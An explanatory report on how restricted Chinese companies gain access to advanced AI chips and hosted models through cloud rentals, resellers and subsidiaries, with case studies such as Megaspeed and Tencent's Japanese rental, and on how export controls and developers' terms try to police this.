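# Transfers of compute contracts and AI model access to intermediaries, and how restrictions on them are policed

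## Rights to use compute and models, and the rules that restrict them

Compute is the capacity to run calculations on computer chips, and training or running an advanced AI model takes a great deal of it. Many companies rent compute from a cloud provider, which runs data centres and sells time on the machines over a network, or from a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Similarly, businesses that use AI models often pay for access without holding a copy of the model. These customers have a contract right, which is a claim under an agreement to use computing capacity or a model, but they do not own the chips or the model.

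Governments bar some companies from obtaining this technology, and some AI developers refuse to serve them. The United States, for example, does not let Chinese companies buy the most advanced AI chips without official permission. Contract rights complicate these bans because a company that holds such a right can let another company benefit from it. A company that does this is an intermediary, and it might be a reseller, a subsidiary, a small cloud firm or a front company. If company A may not buy the chips but company B may, B can sign up for capacity in a data centre and let A's engineers use it from their own offices. B is then the intermediary, and A is the real user, the company whose work runs on the chips whoever signed the contract. Using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, without receiving them, is called remote access.

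Reported rentals by Chinese companies involve thousands of chips, and some of these rentals show no sign of an intermediary. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Tan expects much of the capacity in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. In May 2026, Tan interpreted US law as allowing all of these arrangements, even if the data centres had been in the United States.

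### The rights, and how they pass

Six kinds of right come up again and again in these arrangements.

| Right | What its holder gets | How someone else can come to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved cloud capacity | A set number of chips for a set period, often years | The holder runs another company's work, or gives it log-ins |
| Data centre lease | Space, power and cooling for servers | The tenant's servers serve outside customers |
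| API account | Credentials for sending requests, through a programming interface, to a model on someone else's machines | Other people's requests go in under the holder's credentials |
| Enterprise agreement | Negotiated access for a whole organisation | Affiliates or contractors use it |
| Model licence | A developer's permission to use its model, sometimes with a copy to run | The holder builds a service on the model and sells it |
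| Government licence | Official permission for a transaction that the law otherwise bars | The agency approves a new holder |

The government licence differs from the other five rights because its holder cannot transfer it by private agreement alone. Under *§ 750.10 Transfers of licenses for exports*, the holder needs prior written approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The new holder must be subject to US jurisdiction and take on every duty under the licence, and BIS approves only one transfer of the same licence. Transfers usually arise from company takeovers. In its *Website Notice on Transfers of Licenses* (2009), BIS advised anyone planning a merger or acquisition to consider whether existing licences would need transferring. Whether the other five rights can be transferred depends first on what the parties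 agreed.

Suppose B holds a three-year reservation with a cloud provider and A wants it. B can make an assignment, which passes its contract right to A and leaves the original contract in place. Or A, B and the provider can agree to a novation, in which A replaces B as a party to the contract. In a resale, B keeps its contract and sells the capacity under a separate agreement. Subletting is the equivalent for a lease, where B remains the landlord's tenant and takes in a tenant of its own. Finally, someone can buy B itself. The contract doesn't change, but B has a new ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership.

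Anyone trying to trace the real user will find different provider records depending on the type of transfer. A novation needs the provider's signature, so the provider's records name A. After a resale or a sublet, the records may name only B, and after a takeover they may not change at all. In *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which concerned foreign hackers, not chip controls, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign sub-lessees of rented computing as well as lessees. The order also defines a "reseller account" as one that supplies computing to a person who will then offer it to a third party.

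### Three kinds of restriction

Export controls attach to an item. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, an exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. For AI chips, much depends on total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of a chip's computing power. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. By the estimates in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so Tencent's 15,000 would total about 540 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US rules already restricted exports of certain advanced chips to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries make up Country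 Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran, so these companies can be called D:5 companies.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export mainly as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A change of ownership or control counts as an export only for spacecraft, so a company that signs over its rights in a rack of chips in Ohio has not exported them. Once an item is abroad, BIS can also apply the broader concept of a transfer (in-country), which its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change in the item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The wording leaves unclear whether a chip in Malaysia gets a new end user when a new customer logs in to it from Shanghai.

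Lists of barred parties and sanctions both restrict particular parties, but sanctions reach much further. BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may supply controlled items without a government licence. In October 2023, for instance, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and chip factories then needed a licence to send chips to them or to parties acting for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Because a listing restricts only the supply of items, it did not by itself stop a listed company from renting time on a chip. Sanctions are not limited to items. When the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, or OFAC, blocks a company, the company keeps title to its property but may not exercise an owner's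 powers over it without authorisation. The block also covers companies caught by OFAC's 50 per cent rule, a test of ownership by blocked persons. One sanctions definition of property in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes "services of any nature whatsoever, contracts of any nature whatsoever", and on that wording prepaid computing time is property.

Model developers' own terms are private rules that apply to an account. The developer decides who may sign up, from which countries, and whether a customer may offer the model to others. It can turn away customers whom the law would let it serve, and its ordinary remedy for a violation is to close the account or sue for breach of contract. Much of the restriction on models comes from these terms, because public law now restricts models less. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export control on model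 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the government never enforced it. BIS removed it in November 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Where a developer lets customers download the weights, there may be no account to close, and the developer can rely only on the licence text.

### Why a contract right is hard to follow

Chip shipments can be traced because the seller files export papers, a customs office records the arrival, and inspectors can visit the delivery address. National trade statistics also show shifts in where chips go. According to the National Law Review article, as demand for advanced chips in China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of top importers.

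When a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a company in China, no goods are shipped, so customs offices have nothing to record. Contracts, payments and log-in addresses do provide evidence, but they sit in private files, and the people who hold them may have had no reason to look closely. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that US policy did not require cloud providers to collect information on where their customers were or which chips those customers could use. Banks have long had to carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Chip exporters had similar duties, but sellers of computing time did not, because they sold a service.

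The user can also change overnight. B can give A a log-in one evening and withdraw it the next week, whereas moving servers to a new owner takes trucks and paperwork. Officials first met this problem with hackers. According to the White House order of 2021, foreign actors were moving to replacement infrastructure and destroying evidence before US officials could obtain records through legal process, and foreign resellers made it easier for them to escape detection. Large AI training runs are harder to move. A hacker may need a few servers for a few days, while a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and nobody can quietly relocate a contract the size of Tencent's. Smaller jobs, and the everyday running of finished models, are closer to the hacker's case.

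### How US officials treated cloud service before November 2026

On 13 January 2009, BIS answered an enquiry about how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to grid and cloud computing. It said that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS, 2009). It also said that if a foreign user takes its results out of the cloud, the provider is not the exporter of those results, since the user gets the main benefit of the export, and that the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality.

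The BIS opinion was narrower than is often assumed. BIS wrote that a provider that sends the customer non-public software or manuals may well be exporting them. A US person who knows that a service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work needs a government licence even if the service itself falls outside the regulations. Here, as throughout US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as actual knowledge. BIS also warned that serving some customers might require a Treasury licence under sanctions rules.

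One of the enquirer's questions looks more important now than it would have at the time. Exporters could ship certain computers abroad without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS therefore already restricted remote access to those computers after export. It decided that the condition should not apply to a cloud that pools many systems, where it is impossible to tell which system a given user is on. That was a practical concession to the technology of 2009. Providers often sell AI capacity on quite different terms, and Tencent's deal specified both the model of chip and the number.

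In November 2014 BIS extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, which concerned an online store whose customers use a program on the store's servers without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even where the users were foreign governments and the program was restricted encryption software on a US server, but it said that an export of technology might occur. The opinion does not address renting chips as such. It fits access to a hosted AI model fairly well, since the customer sends in data and gets processed data back, but BIS had not been asked about that case.

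An advisory opinion answers one enquirer about one set of facts, and BIS cautioned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), adds that BIS never meant these opinions as a comprehensive set of rules. An industry nevertheless developed in reliance on them. When the US government imposed controls on advanced chips in October 2022, it did not change its position on cloud services, and CSET concluded in 2023 that the new controls did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips through a cloud provider.

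Tan suggests that leaving remote use of chips unrestricted may have been partly deliberate, because Chinese use of American cloud services gave the US government a view of Chinese AI work, kept customers for American firms and left the government free to restrict access later. Still, it is hard to explain why a company that may not buy a chip should be free to use one around the clock for five years. BIS could act without changing the 2009 opinion by putting conditions on chip export licences. It did so in January 2026, when it published conditions in the Federal Register for licensing certain chip exports to China. These require the final recipient to carry out "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

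The general position changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule, took effect. It requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply D:5 companies with more than a set amount of computing power. BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, which would make Tan's account of the law too generous. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the new rule as narrowing the old position but not entirely overturning it, and providers still rely on the 2009 letter as guidance for ordinary cloud service.

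## Finding the real user of rented compute

The remote access rule depends on who uses the chips, but the customer named in a provider's contract may be someone else. Five questions help identify the real user, and the answers are in different records.

| Question | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Contracts, tenders, order forms | A reseller or subsidiary may have signed |
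| Who pays? | Invoices, deposits, loan and security filings | Money may pass through an affiliate |
| Who owns the signer? | Company registers, audited accounts, share-listing documents | A company's place of incorporation may not be its headquarters |
| Who logs in? | The provider's account and network records | Users can mask their location or work from a foreign office |
| Whose model are the chips training? | The provider's job records, or the finished model | Providers seldom look at what customers run |

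The signature on a contract is the weakest evidence of who uses the compute. Public documents may describe even a well-known customer without naming it. DayOne, a data centre operator based in Singapore, gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, believes this is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

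Payments are harder to disguise, because a small company rarely has billions of its own to spend. An investigator can compare the size of an order with the signer's resources and check how much the customer prepaid. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, agreed to pay about half of a $150 million rental in advance, when around 15% is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). A high deposit leaves a large bank transfer that an investigator can trace from the provider back towards the real user. It is poor evidence of concealment, though, and Moonshot's seems to have reflected its need for chips.

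Company registers often list both an immediate and an ultimate owner, but the country of incorporation can mislead. Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singapore company in the Megaspeed case, described below. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reports that its registered owner is a Cayman Islands company and its ultimate owner is Alibaba Group Holding. Alibaba Group Holding is also incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in China, which makes Apex a D:5 company.

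Log-in addresses have a similar weakness. Tan warns that virtual private networks can hide a user's location, and that a customer can spread a large training run over several clusters so that no provider sees its full size. Even an accurate address may not help much. ByteDance has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, so a connection from Singapore could easily come from a ByteDance engineer. Cloud providers could inspect what their customers run, but Tan notes that they generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy.

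A finished model sometimes contains evidence of the chips used to develop it. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese labs show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese labs can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Such evidence can establish the type of chip, but an investigator would still need to find the building that houses the chips and the contract for their use.

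### Companies that rented from the provider directly

Renting a chip abroad is different from smuggling one into China, even when the chips and countries are the same. The Decoder contrasts ByteDance's rentals with a report in The Information that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of South-East Asian data centres and shipped to China. Before the remote access rule, lawyers generally regarded rentals as lawful, and Chinese companies used them heavily. According to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*, the Financial Times found that training abroad rose steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China.

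The Wall Street Journal traced the servers in INF Tech's Indonesian rental from the chipmaker to the user. According to PC Gamer's account of the investigation, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Each rack holds 72 chips, which accounts for the roughly 2,300 in the Journal's report. Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had helped it secure INF Tech as a client. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

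Someone checking only the sale would have seen a Californian company supplying an Indonesian one. But the Indonesian company already had a Chinese customer, INF Tech, and the supplier knew this. Asking the buyer whether it had a customer lined up, and who introduced them, would have been enough to identify INF Tech.

In March 2026 the Journal reported a much larger plan in Malaysia. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a neocloud, to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing some 36,000 B200 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The Journal cited people familiar with the arrangement, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Aolani would own and run the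 machines and Aivres would supply them. Aolani then had about $100 million worth of hardware, and it was not clear who would fund the order.

Aolani operated openly. Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set it up in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, and it had been leasing servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. The Decoder quotes Aolani as saying that customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. Nvidia did not object to the plan. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, and Tom's Hardware judged the plan lawful. In October 2026 Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, on top of about 80 megawatts for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

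The law changed a month later. The new rule's limit is equal to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA. INF Tech's rental was about seven times that size, and ByteDance's planned cluster was more than a hundred times.

Some deals collapsed around the time of the change. In the largest, Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease about 100,000 chips for five years in the South-East Asian data centres of Oracle, an American provider, for $7 billion, with about 30% upfront. The Financial Times, which reported the deal, described such leases as legal. Neither company named the chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* calculates a price of about $1.60 per chip per hour and suggests that this fits Nvidia's older Hopper generation better than Blackwell. Oracle cancelled the lease in early November after US officials expressed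 concern, according to ChinaTalk. Moonshot abandoned its Indonesian rental of Blackwell Ultra B300 chips from an unnamed neocloud after BIS issued the rule.

### Rentals through a reseller or go-between

*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, an August 2024 Reuters report by Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, found that Chinese universities and laboratories had sought American computing power, often through local companies. It drew on more than 50 tender documents that the buyers had posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year. At least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. The four that named Amazon Web Services all went through Chinese intermediaries instead of dealing directly with Amazon.

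The sums were mostly small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account, supplied by a company called Yunda Technology, that gave it access to servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's cloud but later told Reuters it had not gone ahead. These buyers had little reason to keep the documents private because cloud access was lawful.

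Investigators can also identify the user and the intermediary but not the provider. In a much larger tender, an institute in Suzhou belonging to the University of Science and Technology of China asked for 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 4,000 chips. A company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, but Reuters could not find out whose servers they were. The United States put the university on the Entity List in May 2024.

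Tencent's rental in Japan also went through an intermediary, although the provider seems to have known whom it was serving. Datasection, a Tokyo company that had recently moved from marketing software into data centres, announced a $406 million contract in July 2025 with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Datasection bought 5,000 B200 chips for a site near Osaka. A second contract, worth $800 million, was for a site in Sydney, for which Datasection ordered 10,000 of the newer B300 chips in December. The two contracts account for the $1.2 billion and 15,000 chips in the press reports, so Tan is mistaken in describing all the chips as B200s.

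The Financial Times identified Datasection's customer as Tencent in December 2025. Its sources said that a Tokyo company called NowNaw acted as an intermediary to protect data, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian-language account of the report. Datasection would not identify the customer, and its chief executive told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

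The contract terms contained clues to the customer's identity. ServerNews reports that Datasection can cancel if the United States changes its rules on China again, a right that would be of little use if the customer were not Chinese. Tom's Hardware notes that a Datasection filing put the B200 rental at $3.09 per chip per hour over three years. At that price, 5,000 chips running continuously for three years come to $406 million. The customer had therefore reserved every chip for every hour, consistent with the report that Tencent was the Osaka site's only user.

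Datasection's bankers may have identified Tencent as the user before the press did. A person familiar with the matter told Barron's that the company could not get loans from Japan's main banks because of regulatory and reputational concerns about Tencent, according to UDN's Chinese-language account, *騰訊遠端從日商取得Blackwell算力 技鋼和英業達是伺服器供應商*. Datasection instead raised the money by selling warrants (rights to buy its shares) to a Singapore firm that was already a major shareholder. None of this made the rental unlawful, and Datasection maintained that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips.

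### Capacity bought by a linked firm

A restricted company can also have a subsidiary sign the contract. ByteDance got access to more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, which signed with Nscale, a British neocloud. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The arrangement came to light when Nscale filed to list its shares in the United States. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the filings did not mention ByteDance directly and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

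Using Spring gave ByteDance no legal advantage at the time, since ByteDance could have rented the chips itself. How easily a customer can be traced to its ultimate parent matters more now that the law depends on who that parent is. Spring accounted for three-quarters of Nscale's revenue, and one search for its owner would have led to ByteDance. Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed also ran through a Singapore subsidiary, but they are much harder to interpret because the subsidiary was a creditor as well as a customer.

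### Megaspeed

7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created Megaspeed International in 2023 as an offshore unit in Singapore. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia* summarises the New York Times investigation that brought the company to wide notice in October 2025. Alice Huang led the company. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

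Reports of how much Megaspeed bought range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, largely because they measure different things. The lowest figure is what Huang committed to spend over a year in 2024. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported by Megaspeed and its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, while ChinaTalk refers to reported purchases of at least $7.5 billion. The highest figure comes from internal documents that Reuters reviewed, covering 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. Contracts may not lead to deliveries, so the import figure is the most reliable measure of the hardware Megaspeed received.

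Those internal documents also show where much of the money came from. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes two entries involving Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system, slightly more than Indosat paid for each of its racks. At that price the deposit could have paid for all 615 systems, although Reuters does not report that Megaspeed used it for that.

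Apex also had a claim on equipment. The Straits Times found in Malaysian company records that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security in June 2024, and that the arrangement was still active on 11 November 2026. The Financial Times article *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) described it as a loan with Speedmatrix's whole business as collateral. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, had drawn attention to the link in May 2026. Aolani, by contrast, said that its customers had no claim on its machines. A lender with security over servers is in a stronger position than an ordinary cloud customer, but the security does not show who was using them.

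Megaspeed's ownership is hard to trace beyond its direct owner, a little-known Singapore company called Swiftdata. Swiftdata's only director joined Megaspeed's board in 2023, on the day Alice Huang left it. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm seemed to be there, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing either company. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's office in October 2025 had seen no activity there.

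Even with the internal records, Reuters could not identify the end users of the computing power or tell whether Chinese companies had logged in to it. It also found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba was a major customer of Megaspeed's cloud service. If Alibaba used the chips in Malaysia over a network, the rental resembled ByteDance's from Aolani. Megaspeed broke the law under any reading of the rules if it sent chips to China without a licence. Buying chips with a Chinese customer's deposit may itself have been a breach, depending on legal tests that cover the supply of the chips as well as their use.

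Officials began to suspect diversion when they noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia replied in December 2025 that its staff had visited repeatedly, found the chips where they should be and seen no evidence of diversion. Early in 2026, however, Indonesian police searched the local subsidiary's premises as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found no chips, only server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked. According to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), an unnamed Indonesian official said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.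 That allegation has only one anonymous source, but the empty racks do show that at least some equipment was not in service.

In November 2026 Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai through a loan application. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and its lender's filing included the serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which would not tell them who had bought it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* gives the details. In 2024 Megaspeed had used a rendering of the same project to describe its largest data centre to investors, and Shuoyao confirmed that it provided services to Megaspeed. However, IBTimes UK notes that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted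 the hardware.

US authorities had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. They asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count its chips.

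### When one tenant replaces another

Megaspeed lost its data centre space before it lost access to US exports. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders in a memo that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, would take over all 68.4 megawatts it had reserved for Megaspeed in Malaysia. The memo gave no reason, but people familiar with the matter linked the decision to the US inquiry into who owned Megaspeed. ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the fate of the Nvidia servers seen at Bridge's sites the previous autumn was still unknown.

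When a new tenant moves in, an investigator knows who rents the building but not who owns the servers in it or who the tenant's customers are, and so has to ask the five questions again. No report suggests that Zenlayer served a restricted company. The investigator also has to find out where any equipment the old tenant removed has gone.

DayOne followed Bridge, contacting its lenders from 24 November, immediately after the blacklisting. It later told them that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit that rented 18 megawatts, within 90 days. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne would have to remove all links to Megaspeed before investors would reconsider its plan to sell shares in the United States. Banks had already tightened the language of their loan documents in response to the Bridge episode.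 Lenders learn of tenant changes early because the rent repays the loan, so their files are a good place to look for such changes.

A Chinese company can also gain access by replacing the original customer. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that in 2025 a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data centre had originally set aside for an American cloud company. This happened before the remote access rule, and nothing in the account suggests concealment. But any checks a supplier had made on the American company would have been useless once the lease changed hands.

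### How much of China's compute is rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute that Chinese labs can use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100 chips, which ChinaTalk compares to what the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Dividing 1.2 million by each share gives about 3.6 million H100 equivalents that can be used to train the most advanced models and, if nearly all the rented chips can be used that way, about 6 million in total.

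The estimates come from a model of China's total compute supply. It counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000 as frontier compute, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, because frontier training needs large clusters. Rented chips sit in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so their share rises from a fifth of all compute to a third of frontier compute. In April the same newsletter had put remote access at more than a third of all Chinese compute. The lower November figure comes from a new model and is not evidence that rentals fell. Site data suggest that they grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, recorded growth of about 0.7 million H100 equivalents between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese.

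Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are uncertain because they depend on identifying the tenants, which is difficult even for a single contract. The total would miss a cluster that a Chinese company uses through an unnoticed intermediary, and a building wrongly attributed to a Chinese company would inflate it. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative.

Before the new rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's own data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, so by this rough comparison the overseas leases would add about 8%. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's figure of a fifth, because domestic data centres also do a lot of non-AI work, and the chips that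 Chinese companies rent abroad are generally more efficient than those they can buy at home. The size of the domestic fleet is also uncertain, with published estimates differing by a factor of 15.

The evidence on location is firmer. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. Two belong to DayOne and the third to Bridge, and both landlords have cut ties with Megaspeed or its subsidiary. If investigators could identify the real users in those three data centres, they would have accounted for most of the rented compute that outsiders can currently see.

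## Finding the real user of a model

A company that wants to use thousands of rented chips needs a large contract and a data centre to house them. Using a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers and answers requests over a network, can take little more than an account and a way to pay. The real user of a hosted model is therefore harder to find, and most of the evidence is in the developer's records.

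### What the law restricts

US export controls mostly do not cover hosted models. The closest to a general control was the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, code 4E091, which covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Sending these weights to any country would have required a licence if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It later removed the code together with a companion rule for foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight.

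The removal of 4E091 changed little for hosted models, because their customers never receive the weights. A developer could have answered requests from Beijing without sending anything that 4E091 covered.

The government once restricted access to particular hosted models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which had released its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models three days earlier. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says the letter required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could access the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon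 researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that such an order can also reach business customers whose software sends requests to the model. A foreign employee who uses that software might receive a deemed export without having an Anthropic account.

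### What developers' terms restrict

Developers' contracts are the main means of policing intermediaries, and Anthropic's are a well-documented example. Its *Commercial Terms* limit both business customers and their users to a list of supported countries, so a firm in a supported country can break the terms by letting people in an unsupported one use its account. The clause on resale and competition, as the archive site ConductAtlas reproduces it, bars customers from reselling the service or training competing models without Anthropic's express approval, and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. An archived version of the consumer terms makes account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts and forbids them to help others use the service in prohibited ways, so Anthropic can close an intermediary's account without first proving who the real user was.

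In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing companies whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The policy gives majority ownership as one example of control, so Anthropic could also refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from restricted regions had kept using Anthropic's models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's stated reasons are that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to build competing models.

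The Decoder reported that the Financial Times expected the change to affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring, which rented chips in Norway, and Alibaba's Apex would both fail the ownership test. The location restriction also remained, and Anthropic's consumer terms in June 2026 still referred to the list of supported countries.

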